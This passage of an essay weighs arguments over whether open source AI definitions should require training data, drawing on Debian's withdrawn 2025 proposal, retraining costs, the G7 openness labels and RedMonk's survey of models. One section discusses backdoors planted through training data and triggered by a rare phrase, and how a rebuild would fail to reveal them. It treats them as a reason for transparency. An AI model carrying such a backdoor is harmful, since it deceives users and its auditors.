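| Estimating which examples caused a behaviour | Not enough | Enough only if others can rebuild the dataset | Workable on small problems; very expensive for trillions of tokens |
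| Comparing datasets with small models | Not enough | Enough if others can rebuild a representative sample | Enough, though a sample would do |
| Removing knowledge by filtering and retraining | Not enough; unlearning mostly suppresses it | Allows a similar model, or the same design on the same data after a rebuild | Enough, at the price of a full run |
| Adding a skill, style or subject | Usually enough, through fine-tuning | Helps in choosing new data | Seldom necessary |

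## Whether openness depends on how many people can use it

Some people who want developers to release training data agree that hardly anyone could afford to retrain a model on it. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Mark Dingemanse compared two kinds of release. The French company Mistral put an open source licence on the weights of its 7-billion-parameter model but withheld the data and training code. BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, published most of its code and described how it collected and curated its data. Dingemanse wrote that with a release like BigScience's, anyone with the compute can train their own model and "exercise all the freedoms", though he conceded that "very few parties" could do so.

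Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at Télécom Paris, made much the same argument to fellow Debian contributors in *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). He accepted that people will make most changes to big models by fine-tuning, and that most organisations, including Debian, lack the resources to retrain one. But he argued that some changes are possible only with the full dataset and training pipeline, so a release that includes them is still better than one that doesn't.

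Dingemanse and Zacchiroli both accept that few people can retrain a large model, but they reject premise 3, that a component few can use adds little to openness. They judge a release by what it supplies and permits, not by how many people can take advantage of it. The older definitions of free and open source software take the same approach. They require source code and permission to change it, no matter how few people have the skill or the hardware to do so.

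### Expensive software and the $500 laptop

The LWN commenter farnz thought cost arguments would oblige authors to give away computers. This was a reply to a reader who worried that full training was out of reach for the individual hackers who had shaped free software. That would follow if a model isn't open until such people can train it, because somebody would have to give them a computer.

The cost argument has a slightly different consequence from the one in farnz's example, because it reduces what the author must release. Applied to ordinary software, it would excuse the author of a weather model that runs only on a supercomputer from publishing the source code, and the Open Source Definition has no such exemption. So farnz's example needs some adjustment, but the objection is sound, because premise 3 can't be a general rule about openness unless software that is expensive to run is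 exempt too.

A defender could answer that a programmer can read the weather model's source code on a laptop, whereas nobody can read terabytes of training data. That difference is real, but it is unrelated to the cost of retraining, and people can still search the data without reading all of it.

farnz's other example, a $100 million training run done on a $500 laptop for $100 of electricity, would be a millionfold saving. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for matching a model's performance, a saving of that size would take nearly eight years, if progress continued that long. As with Whisper, a fair comparison without the original data would take a second run by the old method, here at a cost of another $100 million. Withholding the data would make the price of training a bigger obstacle than it already is.

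### The same test applied to training code

Rebuilding a system from its Data Information takes about as much compute as retraining, so premise 3 would also count against requiring Data Information. The OSAID also requires the complete training code, and people who cannot afford to retrain a large model cannot run that code at full scale either.

The best answer is that people learn from reading the code and the description even if they never train anything. For example, they can see how a developer filtered web pages and borrow the method. That seems right, but people also learn from data without retraining. Once studying a release counts as using it, the number of people who can pay for a training run no longer determines what a developer should publish.

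Anyone who applied premise 3 consistently would require the release of only the components that many people can use, which are the weights and the code that runs them. Such a requirement would define open-weight models. Mixtral, another Mistral model with an open source licence, would meet this definition, although it failed the OSI's tests.

### What a few people can do for everyone else

Few people compile their own software, but when an independent group compiles a program's published source code and gets the same file that users download, all of those users have more reason to trust it. In *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?* (2025), Zacchiroli worried about shipping models that "allegedly" come with all their data when nobody has checked by rebuilding them. This reminded him of the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool, in which an attacker hid a backdoor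 in the release files. Russ Allbery (2025), who used to maintain Debian's package of the backgammon program gnubg, wrote in the thread on the proposal that without retraining, "we don't really know if we have the real sources".

Debian would not have to retrain a model every time it builds a package. Thorsten Glaser's counter-proposal (2025) would have accepted a model if a separate rebuild from the same sources gave an "effectively identical" one. Another participant suggested using servers with eight H100s, which sponsors or a crowdfunding campaign could pay for. At the chip speeds used in the earlier table of training costs, one such server would need about 14 hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, and more than two years to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens. One shared server could therefore check many small models, but few current language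 models.

Checking a model this way is also harder than checking a program. In the Pythia reruns, models trained with different random seeds had similar average scores but often gave different answers to individual questions. A backdoor triggered by one rare phrase would hardly change an average, so a rebuild with similar scores would not show that the original model had no backdoor. If the backdoor came from the training data, the rebuilt model would have it too.

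That makes access to the data more important. Allbery pointed out that an attacker who controls a small part of a model's training data can plant a backdoor, and that a company has a financial motive to make its model favour its own products. With the data, people can at least search for such tampering and rebuild smaller models without it. The Stanford check of LAION-5B is an even better example of a few people acting for everyone, because it required no retraining.

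All this depends on someone capable being willing to do the work, which Maffulli doubted. Researchers have done it for Pythia, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the next model. Still, the number of people who can use the data directly is a poor measure of how many benefit from its release, and this is the strongest reply to premise 3.

### Early computers and old data

A reader called josh commented under Brockmeier's report that far fewer people had computers, compilers or documentation in the early days of open source. josh expected training to become more accessible too, and warned against weakening one's values to match "today's limitations".

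The comparison is only partly right. Mo Zhou, who wanted Debian to require training data, explained why in an appendix to the proposal on Debian's website. When the free software movement began, one developer could write a program such as the text editor Emacs and call it free software, but individuals and volunteer communities cannot easily train large AI models. Zhou calls this a "temporary paradox", in which people want to define free AI before they can make any that is useful enough. The early movement had useful programs that met its own standard, so its supporters needed less patience.

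The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, wrote in *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* that hardware is already powerful enough to rebuild language models repeatedly. That is true of small models and some mid-sized ones, but not of the largest.

The risk that developers may discard their training data is a better reason to release it early than general optimism about progress. Allbery suspected that some developers would not keep their data, since they would start over if they wanted a new model. If training becomes cheap in ten years, today's data will be useful only if somebody has archived it. A small example is gnubg, which Debian has shipped since 2001. According to Zacchiroli, its neural network takes up less than 1 MiB, and about 80 MiB of training data is still online, although without a licence. The training code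 is also still available, in an outdated version of Python, so anyone who wants to retrain the network has something to start from.

### The case for a rule that developers can meet

Defenders of the OSAID have a stronger argument about the purpose of a definition. People value the freedoms because they can use them. A small company that downloads a good open-weight model can run it, fine-tune it and sell a product built on it, and would probably have no use for trillions of tokens of training text. If a definition requires the data and almost no useful model qualifies, developers will ignore the definition and the company will be no better off. Under a rule they can meet, developers might at least publish their training code and describe their data. Carrez's remark about practical goals fits this argument better than it fits the claim that data adds little to openness. Zhou concedes in an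 appendix that "nearly no existing AI model that is useful enough" could enter Debian's main archive under the proposal.

This argument about incentives is reasonable, but a standard that few meet can still change what people do. In a message on the Debian proposal, Charles Plessy recalled the Qt software library, whose owner moved it to a free licence in 2000; Debian was credited with helping. However, Qt's owner had the right to change its licence, while AI developers rarely own the text they train on, so the precedent is encouraging only for data they could lawfully release.

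Bradley Kühn of the Conservancy thought the OSI should have held off on publishing a definition and labelled its text as recommendations for the time being. *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024) described the definition's release as a moment that software freedom advocates had feared for decades. The Conservancy set out an aspiration, and noted that nearly every proposal in the history of free software had seemed unrealistic "until it happened".

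### Whether released data would spread power

*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, 2024) argues that openness alone will not spread power over AI while a few companies control the computing resources behind it. This gives the cost argument some support. If the purpose of openness is to let newcomers compete with the largest companies, a dataset they cannot afford to train on will not help them much.

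But the same is true of training code, and even of weights too big for a newcomer to run. Widder, Whittaker and West's argument is a reason to expect less from openness in general, or to want publicly funded compute as well, but not to leave out the data in particular. They also accepted that open systems can make AI more transparent and easier to build on, and those benefits don't depend on weakening anyone's market power.

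Zhou saw the data itself as a source of power. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, Zhou wrote that letting developers hide it sets up "a dataset barrier protecting the monopoly". The two views are compatible because a newcomer needs both data and compute. Releasing the data does little for competition while compute is unaffordable, but missing data can become the main obstacle when compute gets cheaper.

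### Debian's unfinished vote

Debian came close to voting on the question in 2025. Its main archive accepts only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), from which the OSI derived its Open Source Definition. Under the proposal on Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) page, a model released without its original training data or training program could not enter the main archive, even under a free licence. Zhou made the proposal, and eight other developers seconded it.

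Much of the opposition was practical. Allbery thought the data would often be huge and of little interest except to people checking whether a model was free. As gnubg's maintainer, Allbery had often patched the program but never considered changing the training data. Contributors also disagreed about what the proposal required. In a comment on LWN's *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025) was surprised that one developer thought the data obviously had to be in Debian's main archive.

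Storage can be a bigger problem than compute. In *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*, Pappacoda (2025) gave the example of the smallest GPT-2 model, which one project trained in 20 minutes. The original dataset was 40 GB, while Debian's largest package is 1 GB. Pappacoda, who had seconded the proposal, concluded that language models are currently too large for Debian to retrain, but added that not all AI models are language models. Soren Stoutner (2025) made a similar point in reply to Arian Ott, who had questioned an estimate that training costs about €100 million. Plessy asked how the environmental impact of retraining the models Debian ships would compare with that of its existing mass rebuilds and tests.

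Zacchiroli favoured the proposal but wanted the project to decide, before the vote, how often it would retrain models: never, at every package build, or perhaps once per release. In *Re: Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), Allbery had come to think that the main archive already contained models that broke Debian's rules. Allbery thought it would be a bad idea to change the policy just before a new release, and wanted a list of affected packages first.

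On 8 May, Zhou (2025) wrote in *withdrawing Proposal A* that the community was "underprepared" to vote and that somebody needed to scan the archive for affected files. Sam Hartman, who posts in the OSI's forum as hartmans, withdrew another option the same day to avoid "a vote we are not ready for" (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025). Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) on language models addressed a different question, whether contributors may use AI tools in their work for Debian.

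Debian's failure to vote is weak evidence for either side, because Zhou and Hartman withdrew their options for lack of preparation. The most useful suggestion in the thread came from Aigars Mahinovs (2025), who did not consider training data to be source code but wanted Debian to separate the question of which AI counts as free from the question of which free models it has the resources to store and rebuild. Retraining costs would then affect only what Debian ships. After the withdrawal, Allbery wrote that the size of the data posed serious practical problems but was not "a good enough excuse" for abandoning Debian's policy of providing source.

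### Who now asks for the data

The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the four freedoms, is stricter than the OSI. In its slides for FOSDEM 2025, it says that "training data should be free" and that users need to be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. FOSS Force quoted the foundation's position that a machine-learning application isn't free unless all its training data is. According to a Slashdot report (2026) on licences that forbid harmful uses of AI, the foundation also lists "complete training inputs" among the things users need to control their computing. None of these statements makes an exception for models that few people can afford to retrain.

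Governments have since moved part of the way in the same direction. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, which sets out non-binding labels for open models. To use the label "Open Source AI", a developer may leave out training data only where sharing it is "legally or technically impossible", and must then describe what is missing. The ministers did not define "technically impossible", so a developer might try to argue that a dataset is too large to share. The price of retraining does not qualify, because it doesn't stop anyone from sharing data. The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped to draft the text over three months, and acknowledged that the text's exceptions are narrower than the OSAID's.

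The ministers also treated openness as a spectrum. Premise 3 makes a similar assumption, since data can add "little" to openness only if openness comes in degrees. Maffulli had insisted in the OSI's forum that open source is "a binary concept". On that view, openness depends on whether people need the data to exercise the freedoms, not on how many can afford to retrain. The G7 did recognize degrees of openness, but it reserved the highest for models with all their data.

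A few days later, RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) applied the labels to a sample of 68 prominent models. Of these, 28 were closed, and the table shows the results for the other 40. All four labels require the developer to release the weights and the code for running them, free of charge.

| G7 label | Licence | Training code | Training data | Models in RedMonk's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
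| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | All of it | 0 |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | All of it, unless sharing is legally or technically impossible | 0 |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required | 20 |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Not required | Not required | 20 |

RedMonk concluded that the G7 had made the term "open source AI" irrelevant in practice, at least until truly open models become more competitive. Defenders of the OSAID can use the count to show how far a strict definition is from the market. But the count weakens their case for not requiring the data, because none of the 40 models qualified even for the more lenient "Open Source AI" label. A rule requiring all the data would therefore not have disqualified any model that otherwise met the definition. Half of the 40 had restrictive licences. Among the borderline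 cases, IBM had documented its training in detail without publishing the code, and DeepSeek had released some training code but not the full pipeline.

The zeros also depend on which models RedMonk chose. It left out OLMo and Pythia, which come with data, code and weights, because they "aren't particularly competitive" with the models in the sample. That makes sense for a company choosing a model for a product, but less for a researcher, who may find a weaker model more useful if its data is available. Van der Wal and colleagues could not have done their 45 reruns with any of the 40 models that RedMonk counted.
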